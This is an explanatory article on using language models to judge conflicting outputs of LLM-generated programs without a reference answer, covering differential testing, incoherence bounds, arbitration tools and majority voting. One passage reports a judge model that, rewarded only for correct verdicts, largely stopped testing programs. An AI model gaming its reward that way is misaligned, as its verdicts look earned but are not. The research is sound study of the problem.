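# Language models as judges of conflicting program outputs when the correct answer is unknown

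## Judging a program's output when the right answer is unknown

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and checking whether the outputs are correct. A *test oracle* is whatever decides whether the output for a given input is correct. It can be a table of expected values, an older program that people trust, a line of code that checks some property of the output, or a person reading the screen. Barr, Harman and colleagues (2015), in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term to a 1978 paper by William Howden. The *oracle problem* is the difficulty of telling right behaviour from wrong when no oracle is available.

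Language models have made the problem more common. A large language model is a system trained on a very large body of writing to generate text, including program code. A model asked for the same program ten times may write ten different programs, some of which give different outputs on the same input. At least one is then presumably wrong, and often no reference answer exists to show which. The problem is worst for people who do not program. Ma and Eisty (2026), in *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, note that non-experts increasingly rely on AI-generated code that they cannot reliably validate. One remedy is to ask a language model which output fits the task. How far to trust its verdict depends on what information it has and whether it makes the same mistakes as the programs it is judging.

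### Why a reference answer is often missing

The natural place to look for the right answer is the program's *specification*, which describes what the program should do, usually in ordinary language. A complete formal specification would settle most disputes, but developers rarely write one. Barr and colleagues observe that specifications, where they exist at all, quickly go out of date, and that ordinary documentation is often partial and ambiguous.

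A program's output could also be checked against a trusted older version, but a new program has none. It usually has no tests either, since public tests rarely exist before someone has implemented the function, as *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out. For some programs, the right answer is never available for checking, because people write them to find it.

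When code already exists, a tool can run it, record what it returns and treat the record as the expected result. Developers call this regression testing. It is good at catching unintended changes, but it cannot tell whether the recorded behaviour was right. *Differential Testing for Software* (McKeeman, 1998) argues that checking that a result has not changed serves no purpose unless someone knows the result is correct. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) explains that two widely used test generators, EvoSuite and Randoop, nevertheless record expected results this way. A test that expects a wrong result passes on the faulty code that produced it, so anyone who scores tests by whether they pass will count it as a good one.

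In May 2020, a user of the programming language Euphoria reported that its standard library gave 7 as the median of 7 and 9, but 9 as the median of 9 and 7 (CraigWelch, 2020, *Error in median()*). The correct answer is 8 in both cases, but the code returned the first item of any list shorter than three items. A regression tool run on that library would have recorded 7 and 9 as the expected values, so its tests would have failed when someone later fixed the function.

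Asking a language model to write the expected values doesn't remove the difficulty, because the model can get them wrong. In *Nexus*, Huang, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model from 2025, write complete tests from descriptions of programming tasks, then traced each faulty test to its cause by hand. On six of the seven benchmarks, about 80 to 91 percent of the faulty tests had a wrong expected output, and the rest had a bad input. On the seventh, none of the faults came from the input. These percentages cover only how the errors divided, so they don't predict how many errors a newer model would make. They do show that this model had more trouble working out the expected output than choosing an input.

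### Comparing programs with each other

*Differential testing* avoids the need for expected values. A tester runs two or more programs that should do the same thing on the same input and compares their outputs. McKeeman developed the method on C compilers, which translate C source code into a form a machine can execute. He argued for it partly on the grounds that computer time is cheaper than human judgement, so testers should run millions of automatically generated inputs and have people look only at the few on which the programs differ. Gulzar, Zhu and Han's *Perception and Practices of Differential Testing* describes a version used by engineers at Google, who feed one input to two versions of a program.

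When two programs return different outputs for the same input, the difference is strong evidence that at least one of them is faulty. If the input has exactly one correct output, the programs cannot both be right, though the comparison does not identify which is wrong. McKeeman warned that, depending on the requirements, two outputs may differ and both be correct. The C standard, for example, leaves a number of choices to compiler writers.

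In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested compilers on programs that have only one meaning under the language standard, so that any disagreement between compilers pointed to a real bug. Their tool, Csmith, generates these programs at random while avoiding 191 kinds of behaviour that the standard leaves undefined and 52 that it leaves unspecified. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs. They decided which compiler was at fault by majority vote, which they called a heuristic. They never saw a majority of compilers produce the same wrong result, or even two unrelated compilers do so, but they acknowledge that this method would miss an error common to every compiler.

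They attributed the good record to compilers differing greatly in their internal representations of a program, where most of the bugs arise. That is a reason to hesitate before applying the result to programs from a language model, which don't come from separate teams that had the chance to make different mistakes. He and colleagues treat each program sampled from a model as an independent attempt at the task. The draws may well be statistically independent, but a model that tends to misread a certain phrase will misread it again on the next draw.

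### One list and three medians

Suppose the task is "return the median of a list" and the input is [5, 1, 4, 2]. Program A sorts the list to get 1, 2, 4, 5, averages the two middle values and returns 3. Program B also sorts the list but returns the lower middle value, 2. Program C doesn't sort the list, so it averages the middle values 1 and 4 and returns 2.5.

C has a bug under any reading of "median". B is harder to judge. Most textbooks average the middle pair, but some applications need a value that occurs in the list, and for them the lower middle value is a legitimate convention. A judge cannot choose between A and B from the six-word task, but one more sentence would settle it. *Large Language Models as Test Case Generators* (2024) contains a median task whose description defines the median of an even-length list as the average of the two middle numbers, and B is wrong under that definition.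 The task's worked example, which uses the list [1, 3, 2, 5] and the expected value 2.5, doesn't catch the bug in C. The two middle items of the unsorted list are 3 and 2, so C also returns 2.5.

Gaps like B's are common. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026) includes programs that strong code models wrote from short task descriptions without edge cases. One program divides a sum of money into equal shares and returns an empty list when the number of shares is zero, but the researchers' rules required an error. Because the description omitted this case, neither a person nor a model could have known from it which behavior to choose.

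A, B and C are *candidate programs*: several programs produced for the same specification. *Creative and Correct* (2024) adopts the word "candidate" so as to keep a model's response apart from an actual solution, which has to be functionally correct. The list [5, 1, 4, 2] is a *distinguishing input*, an input on which two candidate programs give different outputs. Not every list is one, and different lists divide the programs differently:

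| Input | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| [5, 1, 4, 2] | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| [3, 1, 2] | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| [1, 2, 4, 5] | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| [1, 2, 3] | 2 | 2 | 2 |

An *output cluster* is a group of candidate programs that give identical outputs on the inputs tried, so the clusters depend on which inputs the tester chooses. A tester who tries only [3, 1, 2] puts A and B in one cluster and C in another. One who tries only [1, 2, 4, 5], a list already in order, puts A and the buggy C in one cluster and B in another. If the tester tries all four lists, each program is in its own cluster.

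The *largest-cluster rule* chooses a program from the biggest output cluster, without asking a model to judge. He and colleagues use a related rule that groups programs by similar rather than identical behaviour. On [3, 1, 2], the largest-cluster rule correctly discards C. On the full table, it cannot choose a program because every cluster has only one member. If a model had written six more programs without the sorting step, the rule would choose one of those, because they would form the largest cluster. This would be a *shared error*, the same mistake made by several programs, samples or judges, so that their agreement hides it. When previously accepted programs disagree about a test, *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) records a disagreement rather than calling the test false, because accepted programs may contain defects or share them.

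Two measures describe how a model does on such tasks. *Pass@1* is the share of tasks for which the single program returned is correct. *Incoherence* is the probability that two independently sampled programs for a task disagree on a random input. Valentin, Madadi and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Correctness Without Oracles in LLM-Based Code Generation*, who introduced the second measure, write it as

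I = P( Π₁(X) ≠ Π₂(X) ),

where Π₁ and Π₂ are two programs drawn independently from the model for the same task and X is an input drawn from some realistic distribution. Suppose a model writes A, B and C equally often, and averaging is the correct convention. One draw in three is then correct, so pass@1 on this task is 1/3. Two draws disagree on [5, 1, 4, 2] unless they are the same program, which gives 2/3. The corresponding figures for the other three lists are 4/9, 4/9 and 0, and if all four lists are equally likely the incoherence comes to 7/18, or about 0.39. Anyone can estimate that number by running the programs. Pass@1 requires knowing that A is right.

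### What an arbiter knows

An *arbiter* is a language model asked which of several conflicting outputs fits the specification. It has the specification, the input on which the programs disagree, their outputs, and sometimes their code. It does not have the correct output, and in the median example it has no more information about the intended convention than the programs' author had.

The arbiter's prompt can include the programs' code or leave it out. Prompts for the neighbouring task of writing test oracles usually include it. *Large Language Models for Software Testing* (2025) reports that, in the work it surveys, 75 percent of prompts contain the program under test, 55 percent some contextual information and only 10 percent examples. Code could help an arbiter notice that C never sorts, but it could also mislead. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* summarises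 experiments by Konstantinou and colleagues, who found that oracles written by language models tend to capture what a program actually does instead of what its developer intended. An arbiter that reads B's code may likewise assume that B returns the lower middle value by design when this was a mistake.

Before giving its verdict, a model may write out a *reasoning trace*, the intermediate steps to the answer. Here the trace might sort the list, pick out 2 and 4, and average them. A single trace can contain a slip, such as dropping a number while sorting. The usual safeguard is *self-consistency*, which means sampling several reasoning traces for one question and taking the most frequent final answer. If three traces out of five end in 3, the verdict is 3. This can correct for an arithmetic slip, but not for shared error, which also occurs among one judge's samples when every trace starts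 from the same wrong assumption about even-length lists.

An arbiter can make two kinds of error. *False rejection* is calling correct behaviour wrong, and *false acceptance* is calling wrong behaviour correct. If averaging is the intended convention and the arbiter picks 2.5, it falsely rejects A and falsely accepts C. Barr and colleagues define the absence of each error relative to a ground truth, an ideal oracle that always gives the right answer. A test oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so that it never falsely accepts, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so that it never falsely rejects. A judge that rejects every output is sound but useless, so either error rate alone is weak evidence of a judge's quality.

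Their definition also allows an oracle to return no verdict on some inputs. A language model judging conflicting outputs needs this option because sometimes the accurate answer is that the specification does not settle which output is correct. If the model must pick a winner, it will pick one even then, and its choice will reflect whichever convention was more common in its training data.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

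A proof about agreement or voting holds for every present or future model that meets its assumptions, so the only doubt is whether those assumptions hold. Valentin and colleagues assume that each task has one correct function, which lets them infer an error from any disagreement. For "return the median of a list", that assumption means A and B can't both be correct.

In controlled experiments, researchers know the correct outputs but withhold them from the model. These conditions are necessary for counting false acceptances and false rejections directly, or for changing one factor, such as whether the code is shown, and observing the effect on the verdicts. The tasks tend to be short functions with tidy descriptions, and the "correct" label usually rests on a finite set of tests that a faulty program can pass, as C does on [1, 3, 2, 5]. Error rates are also specific to the models tested,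 so a rate measured on a 2024 model is weak evidence about one released in late 2026, although a mechanism that produced the errors may persist.

Studies of real projects use code that people use and bugs that people reported, rather than tidy tasks. They can show whether a method finds faults that developers agree are faults. They usually cannot count all the faults a method misses, because nobody knows how many bugs the project still contains. These studies use the developers' response, typically a fix or a refusal to fix, as a substitute for ground truth, but developers sometimes decline to repair behaviour that is wrong.

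A literature review can show what researchers have tried and what they have neglected. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), for example, sorts 83 studies by what gives each verdict its authority. But a review adds no new measurements of how often an arbiter is right, and any weakness common to the studies also affects the review's totals.

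## How a language model is asked to choose between conflicting outputs

An arbitration starts with a specification and ends with one program. The usual steps are:

1. Sample several candidate programs from a language model.
2. Find distinguishing inputs.
3. Run every candidate on those inputs.
4. Group the candidates into output clusters.
5. Show the arbiter the specification, an input and the conflicting outputs, and ask which output fits.
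6. Combine the verdicts, if there was more than one question.
7. Return a program from the winning cluster.

Only step 5 requires a judgement about what the task means. Steps 3 and 4 are ordinary computation, so the arbiter receives the programs' actual outputs rather than a model's predictions of them.

A judge cannot pick a correct program if the model never wrote one, so researchers first sample a varied set of programs, using a setting called temperature to control the randomness. *S∗* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2025) drew 16 programs per task at a temperature of 0.7. Raising it to 0.95 did not increase the share of tasks with at least one correct program. Many systems then discard candidates that fail the worked examples in the specification. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (Cho, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this before comparing any programs. This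 filter doesn't depend on a model's judgment, but it is weak. In one task worked through in the paper, all ten candidates passed the examples and three were still wrong.

To compare program outputs in *Semantic Voting*, Jiang, Yi and Zhu (2026) gave each program five seconds per input and rounded decimal numbers to six places, so that 0.3 and 0.30000000000000004 would fall in the same cluster. If a program crashed, they recorded the type of error but not its message, because messages can vary from run to run.

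### Finding inputs on which the programs differ

The simplest method is *fuzzing*, running the programs on large numbers of random inputs. It works well when their outputs often differ. *LLM-Powered Test Case Generation for Detecting Bugs in Plausible Programs* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a task that asks whether three whole numbers from 1 to 10 are 5, 5 and 7 in some order. A faulty program checks only whether they add up to 17. Of the 1,000 allowed triples, 72 expose the fault, so 50 random triples have about a 98 percent chance of including one. If the fuzzer ignored the limits and drew numbers from 1 to 1,000, it would need more than eight million attempts on average to find one.

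*Symbolic execution* searches more deliberately. A tool runs the code with symbols in place of values and records the conditions that lead down each path through it. A solver then looks for values that meet those conditions. Cho and colleagues search for an input x that satisfies

C(x) ∧ PC(x) ∧ (EO₁(x) ≠ EO₂(x)).

Here C(x) means that x obeys the limits stated in the task, and PC(x) means that x leads execution down the path the tool is exploring. EO₁(x) and EO₂(x) are the results of running the two programs on x, including any errors and any changes to the input. One task asks for the largest product of any non-empty selection of numbers from a list. The solver found the list [0, 0, −1], for which one program returned 0 and another returned 1. The right answer is 0, since every selection from that list gives either 0 or −1.

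Loops and branches multiply the number of paths, so the search needs a time limit. Cho and colleagues allow 15 seconds per comparison and about 3.9 seconds per path. If the solver has found no difference by then, they treat the programs as equivalent, which can put a faulty program in the same cluster as a correct one. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen (2026) add in *ExPairT-LLM* that fuzzing and symbolic execution both tend to fail on tasks with complicated rules for valid inputs.

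A language model can also read two programs and suggest an input on which their outputs differ. *Mokav* (2024) argues for this approach on the grounds that earlier search methods do not use recent advances in understanding program semantics. In the median example, a model that identifies program B as returning the lower middle value can immediately suggest a list of even length. The suggestion may be wrong, but running both programs on that input shows whether they differ there. A model's claim that two programs never differ is harder to check.

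Jiang and colleagues compared four sources of inputs on HumanEval+, a set of 164 short Python tasks with extensive hidden tests. They kept the same 100 candidate programs per task and changed only the inputs. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which they selected a correct program using the largest-cluster rule with a preference for programs that ran without errors. They used no arbiter, so the differences come from how well the inputs separated the programs.

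| Source of inputs | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model lists kinds of input, then writes examples of each | 99.3 | 97.2 | 95.1 |
| Model writes inputs directly | 97.8 | 95.8 | 94.5 |
| Random inputs | 94.2 | 89.4 | 93.9 |
| Only the examples in the task | 95.0 | 86.6 | 90.9 |

Asking the model to list kinds of input first, such as "an empty list" or "a sorted list with duplicates", gained only one or two tasks per model over asking for inputs directly. Random inputs lost nine tasks with Gemini 3 Flash and only one with Flash Lite. For short functions like these, asking a model for inputs is a sensible default. The comparison did not include symbolic execution.

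### When the input itself is invalid

A distinguishing input is useful only if the specification allows it. Suppose the median task requires the list to contain at least one number. On an empty list, one correct program might stop with an error and another might return 0. Neither is wrong, because the task doesn't define a result for empty lists. An arbiter that has to choose between the error and the 0 will reject a correct program.

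Liu and colleagues found that 40.10 percent of test inputs were invalid when a model wrote them directly from the limits stated in the task. Their main experiments used GPT-3.5 Turbo, an OpenAI model from early 2024, so the rate for a current model is probably lower. They report that models handled simple formats, such as two whole numbers, but struggled with requirements such as a square matrix with increasing rows.

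Adding more program variants doesn't prevent false alarms caused by invalid inputs. Liu and colleagues ran several methods on programs known to be correct, so every alarm was false. One method, an adapted version of Differential Prompting, has a model write the inputs directly and takes the majority output of several program variants as the expected output. As the number of variants rose from two to ten, false alarms caused by a wrong expected output fell from 14.0 to 1.7 per 100 inputs. Those caused by invalid inputs stayed at 26 or 27, because a majority vote can't make an invalid input valid.

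Their own tool, TrickCatcher, prompts the model to write a short program that generates inputs within the limits, and then runs that program. The model has to turn the limits into code only once, instead of following them for every input it writes. In the same test, TrickCatcher raised no false alarms from invalid inputs. On a separate set of faulty C++ programs, having the model write a generator instead of the inputs themselves raised the share of alarms that pointed to real bugs from 47 to 70 percent.

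Symbolic execution can have the same problem, since the solver may find a difference on an input outside the task's limits. Cho and colleagues give the solver those limits as assumptions, which excludes such inputs from its search. Adding the limits to the programs as checks would be simpler, but each check creates another way for a program to fail, and the solver wastes time exploring those failures. Their method needs explicitly stated limits, which HumanEval+ does not provide.

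Invalid inputs can also lead to wrong choices when there is no arbiter. Jiang and colleagues tested a common voting rule that discards any program that crashes on any generated input. With the three Gemini models, this rule chose a correct program on 44 to 77 percent of HumanEval+ tasks, while taking the first program with valid syntax was right on 91 to 97 percent. Three rules that kept crashing programs as candidates all scored above 92 percent, so the losses came largely from discarding correct programs that had crashed on inputs they were never meant to handle.

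### Predicting, choosing or accepting an output

Suppose the distinguishing input is [5, 1, 4, 2], and the specification defines the median of an even-length list as the average of its two middle numbers. There are four common ways to put the question to a model. The third column gives how many questions each needs for one input when the programs fall into *n* clusters.

| Form | Example | Questions | Can the model reject every output? |
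|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | What is the median of [5, 1, 4, 2]? | 1 | Yes, by giving a different one |
| Choose from a list | Is it 3, 2 or 2.5? | 1 | Only if the list includes "none of these" |
| Choose between two | Is it 3 or 2? | *n*(*n* − 1)/2 for all pairs | Only if "neither" is allowed |
| Accept or reject one | Is it 3? | *n* | Yes |

To predict an output, the model must work through the program's computation without running code. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write complete tests for correct programs, about 31 in every 100 tests wrongly reported a bug, and 29 of those 31 had the wrong expected output.

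Language models seem to be better at selecting the correct output from several choices than at predicting it from scratch, according to experiments in *Oracle-guided Program Selection from Large Language Models* (Fan, Ruan and colleagues, 2024). One likely reason is that checking an answer often takes less work than computing it. On the list [3, 1, 2], program C returns 1, which a judge can rule out without sorting because 1 is the smallest of three different numbers. The options also show the judge which part of the problem is difficult. For example, seeing both 3 and 2 as answers for [5, 1, 4, 2] gives it a reason to look up the rule for even-length lists.

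Some of the advantage of multiple choice may come from lucky guesses, though. If one of two outputs is correct, a model that picks between them at random is right half the time, while a model that guesses a number from scratch is almost never right. Higher accuracy on a multiple-choice question therefore doesn't by itself show that the model understands the task better.

The same caution applies to choosing between lists and pairs. *Time to REFLECT* (2026), which tests judges on the work of AI research agents rather than on program outputs, found that accuracy dropped when a judge had to pick the one sound piece of work from a set with four to seven flawed alternatives instead of from a pair. A random guess would be right 50 percent of the time on a pair but only 13 to 20 percent of the time on the larger sets, so some drop was to be expected.

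Each pair is easier to judge, but there can be many pairs. He and colleagues measured how much prompt text GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI model from 2025, needed to judge 18 whole programs per task. Scoring each program separately took about 13 million tokens (words or parts of words) over the whole benchmark. Comparing programs in pairs took about 100 million, even though they sampled only 54 of the 153 possible pairs per task. They asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, to guard against a judge that favours whichever option comes first. *OpenDeepThink* (2026) puts the two options in random order instead, which takes less compute. Grouping programs with identical outputs into clusters also saves money, because one comparison between two clusters covers all the programs in both.

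Yes-or-no questions have a different weakness. A model can score well on them by nearly always giving the same answer. In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to accept or reject single programs, on a set where 85 percent of the programs were wrong. When they rewarded it only for correct verdicts, it largely stopped testing the programs. Its tool calls fell from 4.9 per program to fewer than one, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56 and 58 percent. They fixed this by giving a correct rejection little reward unless the model also produced a valid input on which the program failed. During training, they could confirm the failure against a reference solution. Without one, running the program on that input shows what the program returns but not whether that output is wrong.

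A model that must choose from a list of outputs will select a wrong program when none of the outputs is right, and its answer will look just like a correct one. Suppose the model never wrote program A. The remaining outputs for [5, 1, 4, 2] are 2 and 2.5, and both are wrong under the definition. A model that predicts the output could still produce 3, and one that answers yes or no for each output could reject both. A "none of these" option helps, but to use it well the model has to determine that the correct output is missing, which may be as hard as predicting it.

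If the specification is ambiguous, a person can answer a multiple-choice question instead of the language model. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, generate such questions to find out which program a user intended.

### LLMCodeChoice

The approach originated with LLMCodeChoice, a tool that Fan and colleagues built on their observation. They criticized earlier ways of selecting programs, arguing that tests written by a model were often redundant or could not separate correct programs from incorrect ones, and that a majority vote gave developers no clear reason to trust the result.

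LLMCodeChoice samples programs from a model and uses fuzzing and symbolic execution to search for inputs on which they differ (Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen). It runs the programs on those inputs and gives a language model the task description and the outputs. For each input, the model selects the output most likely to be correct, and the tool uses these selections to choose a program. For example, if the task is to compute a median, the tool might find the input [5, 1, 4, 2], on which the programs return 3, 2 and 2.5. If the model selects 3, the tool returns program A, which produced that output.

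The procedure also produces a set of inputs with their chosen outputs, which a developer can review without reading any code. Someone who wanted the lower middle value would see that 3 was not the intended answer. Fan and colleagues found that these pairs exposed gaps and ambiguities in task descriptions, as well as some incorrect reference solutions in the benchmarks they used.

The main weakness is that the selection relies on the model being right. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen criticise LLMCodeChoice for assuming that the model is always right. If the model picks 2.5 in the example, that one answer eliminates the only correct program.

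### S∗

S∗, the system of Li and colleagues, changes both how it finds inputs and how it combines verdicts. It first samples 16 candidate programs and tries to improve them. It runs each one on the task's public examples and shows the model any wrong outputs or error messages so that the model can revise the program. Each program gets at most two rounds of revision, or fewer if it passes every example sooner.

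The selection stage then works as follows:

1. A model writes a first set of test inputs from the task description.
2. S∗ runs all the programs on these inputs and groups them by output.
3. For each pair of clusters, it draws one program from each and asks the model for new inputs that would distinguish those two programs.
4. It runs both programs on the new inputs and gives the results to the model, which chooses the better program. The winner's cluster gets a point.
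5. S∗ returns a random program from the cluster with the most points.

The model proposes inputs, S∗ runs the programs on them, and the model judges the real results, so it never has to predict an output. Li and colleagues designed the system this way because they found that predicted outputs misled the selection. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. They report that choosing programs by model-written tests with predicted outputs averaged 53.1 percent, slightly below the 53.8 percent from using the public examples alone. But the four scores behind the 53.1, all for models from 2024, average 55.3. So the predicted outputs seem to have helped a little, though less than S∗ did.

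Writing new inputs for each pair helps because a general set of inputs may separate two clusters only on an obscure case that is hard to judge. A model shown both programs can look for a more revealing input.

However, S∗ never uses the new inputs to split a cluster. Suppose the only starting input for the median task is [3, 1, 2], which puts programs A and B in the same cluster. If that cluster wins, S∗ picks one of them at random, so half the time it returns B, which is wrong under the averaging definition. A more accurate judge would not fix this, because it only chooses between the two clusters.

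### ExPairT-LLM

Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen designed ExPairT-LLM to catch this kind of hidden difference. They start from *exact learning*, a branch of learning theory in which a learner identifies an unknown target by questioning an oracle. When the target is a program, the learner can ask whether an output is right for a given input (a *membership query*) or whether a program satisfies the task (an *equivalence query*). If the answer to an equivalence query is no, the oracle also gives a counterexample.

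Neither question suits a language model well. Finding the right output through yes-or-no questions could take a great many of them, and confirming that a whole program is correct is too hard. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen replace both with comparisons:

- A *pairwise membership query* gives the model the task, some inputs and two sets of outputs, and asks which set fits the task better.
- A *pairwise equivalence query* gives the model the task and two programs, and asks for a valid input on which they differ. If the model can't find one, it answers "NO_DIFF".

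The prompt for the membership query shows the programs' outputs, labeled "Program 1" and "Program 2", but not their code. Leaving out the code keeps the model from treating whatever the code does as intended. The model must answer with one of the two labels and no explanation, so it cannot indicate that both sets of outputs are wrong or that the task is ambiguous.

The whole algorithm goes like this:

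1. Put all the candidates in one group and run them on the starting inputs. In the experiments there were usually 25 candidates, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote five starting inputs.
2. Split the group into output clusters.
3. Ask a pairwise membership query for every pair of clusters, and give the winner of each comparison one point.
4. Keep the cluster with the most points and discard all the others.
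5. Take the first program in that cluster and compare it with each of the others by a pairwise equivalence query.
6. When the model suggests an input, run both programs on it. If their outputs are the same, ignore the suggestion. If they differ, go back to step 2 with only the surviving cluster and only this new input.
7. If none of the comparisons produces a real difference, return the first program in the cluster.

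The scoring rule in steps 3 and 4 is *Copeland's method*, a voting system that compares every pair of candidates and elects the one with the most wins. A correct cluster may survive a wrong verdict because the judge's other verdicts still count. The loop must end because each return to step 2 splits the surviving cluster into smaller ones.

In the worst case, the algorithm makes one query of each kind for every pair of programs, or 300 of each kind for 25 programs. It usually makes far fewer because many programs behave alike and step 4 discards whole clusters at once. On HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+, it averaged 16.1 membership queries and 9.6 equivalence queries per task. The judge was o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024.

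### ExPairT-LLM applied to the median task

This example again uses programs A, B and C, with the specification that requires averaging the two middle numbers of an even-length list. The only starting input is [3, 1, 2], with which S∗ could not distinguish A from B.

A and B return 2 and C returns 1, so there are two clusters and one membership query, in which the model must choose 2 or 1 as the median of [3, 1, 2]. The model should pick 2, which gives the point to the cluster with A and B and eliminates C.

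ExPairT-LLM now gives the model the code of A and B and requests an input on which they differ. Suppose the model suggests [5, 1, 4, 2]. Running the programs gives 3 for A and 2 for B, which confirms the difference and splits the cluster in two. In a second membership query, the model chooses whether 3 or 2 fits the task better. The output 3 matches the definition in the specification, so A wins. A is now alone in its cluster, and the algorithm returns it after two membership queries and one equivalence query.

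If the model had suggested [1, 2, 3] instead, both programs would have returned 2 and the algorithm would have ignored the suggestion. With no other program left to compare, it would have returned whichever of A and B came first. A failed suggestion can therefore leave a wrong program undetected, although it can't directly remove a correct one.

Another gap is that the check in step 6 confirms only that the outputs differ, not that the input is valid. The prompt tells the model to keep to the function's description, but nothing enforces this. If the model suggested an empty list, and A stopped with an error while B returned 0, the input would pass the check. The model would then be asked which output fits the task, even though the task description doesn't cover empty lists, and if it chose B, A would be eliminated. Writing the input limits into code, as TrickCatcher does, would make this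 less likely.

A small tournament also offers little protection against a wrong verdict. If the starting input is [5, 1, 4, 2], all three programs are in separate clusters. Suppose the judge correctly prefers A's 3 to B's 2 but wrongly prefers C's 2.5 to A's 3, leaving A with one point. If the judge also prefers 2.5 to 2, C wins with two points. If it prefers 2, all three programs have one point each, and the published algorithm takes the first in its list. With more clusters, a correct one can lose a comparison and still win, as long as the wrong ones also lose comparisons to each other.

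Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen also limit the programs they consider. A program has to be *stateless*, meaning its output depends only on its input, not on anything stored from earlier runs. This excludes programs written to update a database, for example, since they may return nothing to compare. A program also has to be *deterministic*, meaning it gives the same output every time it runs on the same input. A program that shuffles a list could give two different outputs for the same input, and the difference would give a judge no useful information. Finally, a program has to finish running, though a time limit can exclude most programs that don't.

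The most demanding assumption is that at least one candidate is correct. Yuviler and Drachsler-Cohen prove that the algorithm returns a correct program if this assumption holds and the judge never errs. In their main comparison with earlier methods, they excluded tasks for which none or all of the candidates were correct. A developer with a new task can't do the same, because the developer doesn't know whether any candidate is correct.

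## What can be proved about agreement, votes and tournaments

Even without knowing which candidates are correct, a developer can measure how often they disagree. Disagreement puts a lower limit on how often they are wrong, as Valentin, Madadi and colleagues proved in *Incoherence as Oracle-less Measure of Error in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026). Let the *error* E be the probability that one program sampled from the model gives the wrong output on a random input X:

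E = P( Π(X) ≠ f(X) ),

where f is the correct function. With I for the incoherence, the chance that two such programs disagree on X, the theorem is

I ≤ 2E.

Two programs that are both right on an input give the same output, so whenever they disagree, at least one of them is wrong. The probability that at least one of two events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. Each program is wrong with probability E, so the two disagree with probability at most 2E.

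Suppose a model writes ten programs for the median task. On the input [5, 1, 4, 2], six return 3, three return 2 and one returns 2.5. Two programs drawn at random with replacement agree with probability 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so the incoherence on this input is 0.54 and the error is at least half that, 0.27. If the specification asks for the average of the two middle numbers, 3 is right and the error is 0.40.

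A simpler argument gives a better limit here. At most six of the ten programs return the right output, whichever it is, so the error is at least 0.40. This limit is never lower than half the incoherence, but it requires knowing the size of the largest cluster, whereas a tester can estimate incoherence using only two programs at a time.

Half the incoherence is close to the true error when errors are rare. If one program in a hundred is wrong, two draws disagree with probability 0.0198, so the error is at least 0.0099. When errors are common, two draws are often both wrong, and they agree if they make the same mistake. In the extreme case, all ten programs return 2, and the incoherence is 0 while the error, under the averaging definition, is 1. Even complete agreement therefore puts no upper limit on the error. In the experiments by Valentin and colleagues, about a third of the tasks with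 some error showed no disagreement at all.

Valentin and colleagues also prove the inequality for whole programs. The probability that two programs differ on at least one input is at most twice the probability that a program is wrong on at least one input. If a model writes A, B and C equally often, two draws differ two times in three, so the inequality implies that at least a third of its programs are faulty, though in fact two thirds are. Nobody can apply this version exactly, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every possible input.

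With sampled inputs, a tester can at least work out how many comparisons are enough. If the incoherence is at least ε, then

N = ⌈ log(δ) / log(1 − ε) ⌉

comparisons will reveal a disagreement with probability at least 1 − δ. To find an incoherence of 1 percent with 95 percent probability takes 299 comparisons. Each one needs a new input and two new programs, which makes 598 programs for one task. Valentin and colleagues saved money by generating ten programs per task and reusing them, so the guarantee in their experiments covers those ten programs and not everything the model might write.

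### When a disagreement is not an error

Valentin and colleagues write that their method "never produces false positives". If the error is zero, the inequality implies that the incoherence is zero too, so any disagreement means there is a real error. This assumes that each input has only one correct output.

On the six-word median task, a model that writes programs like A and B equally often has an incoherence of 0.5 on [5, 1, 4, 2], even though both programs may be correct. The same happens when a task allows several answers, such as a list of names in any order.

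Their experiments could not have exposed this problem. The researchers counted any difference from the benchmark's reference program as an error, and two programs that differ from each other can't both match the reference. The experiments would therefore have shown no false positives even if some of the references had been wrong. The researchers do acknowledge that benchmark descriptions may be ambiguous and reference programs incorrect.

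### Condorcet's jury theorem

A disagreement shows that something is wrong but not which output to keep. The obvious way to decide is by majority vote, either among programs (the largest-cluster rule) or among an arbiter's answers (self-consistency).

The classic result about majorities is the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, state it for a choice between two options, one of which is correct. There are two conditions. Each voter must be right with the same probability p, which has to be more than 1/2, and the votes must be independent, meaning that learning that one voter was wrong does not change the chance that another was. The probability that a majority of n voters is right (for odd n) then rises with every increase in n, and it approaches 1. It is

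P(majority correct) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over all k greater than n/2,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. Five independent votes with an accuracy of 0.70 give a majority that is right with probability 0.84. With 25 votes it is 0.98.

If a model misreads one question in five, always in the same way, and is right 87.5 percent of the time on the rest, its single-vote accuracy is still 0.8 × 0.875 = 0.70. On a question it misreads, every vote is wrong, so the majority is too.

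| Votes | Accuracy if errors are independent | Accuracy if the model always misreads one question in five |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 11 | 0.92 | just under 0.80 |
| 25 | 0.98 | just under 0.80 |

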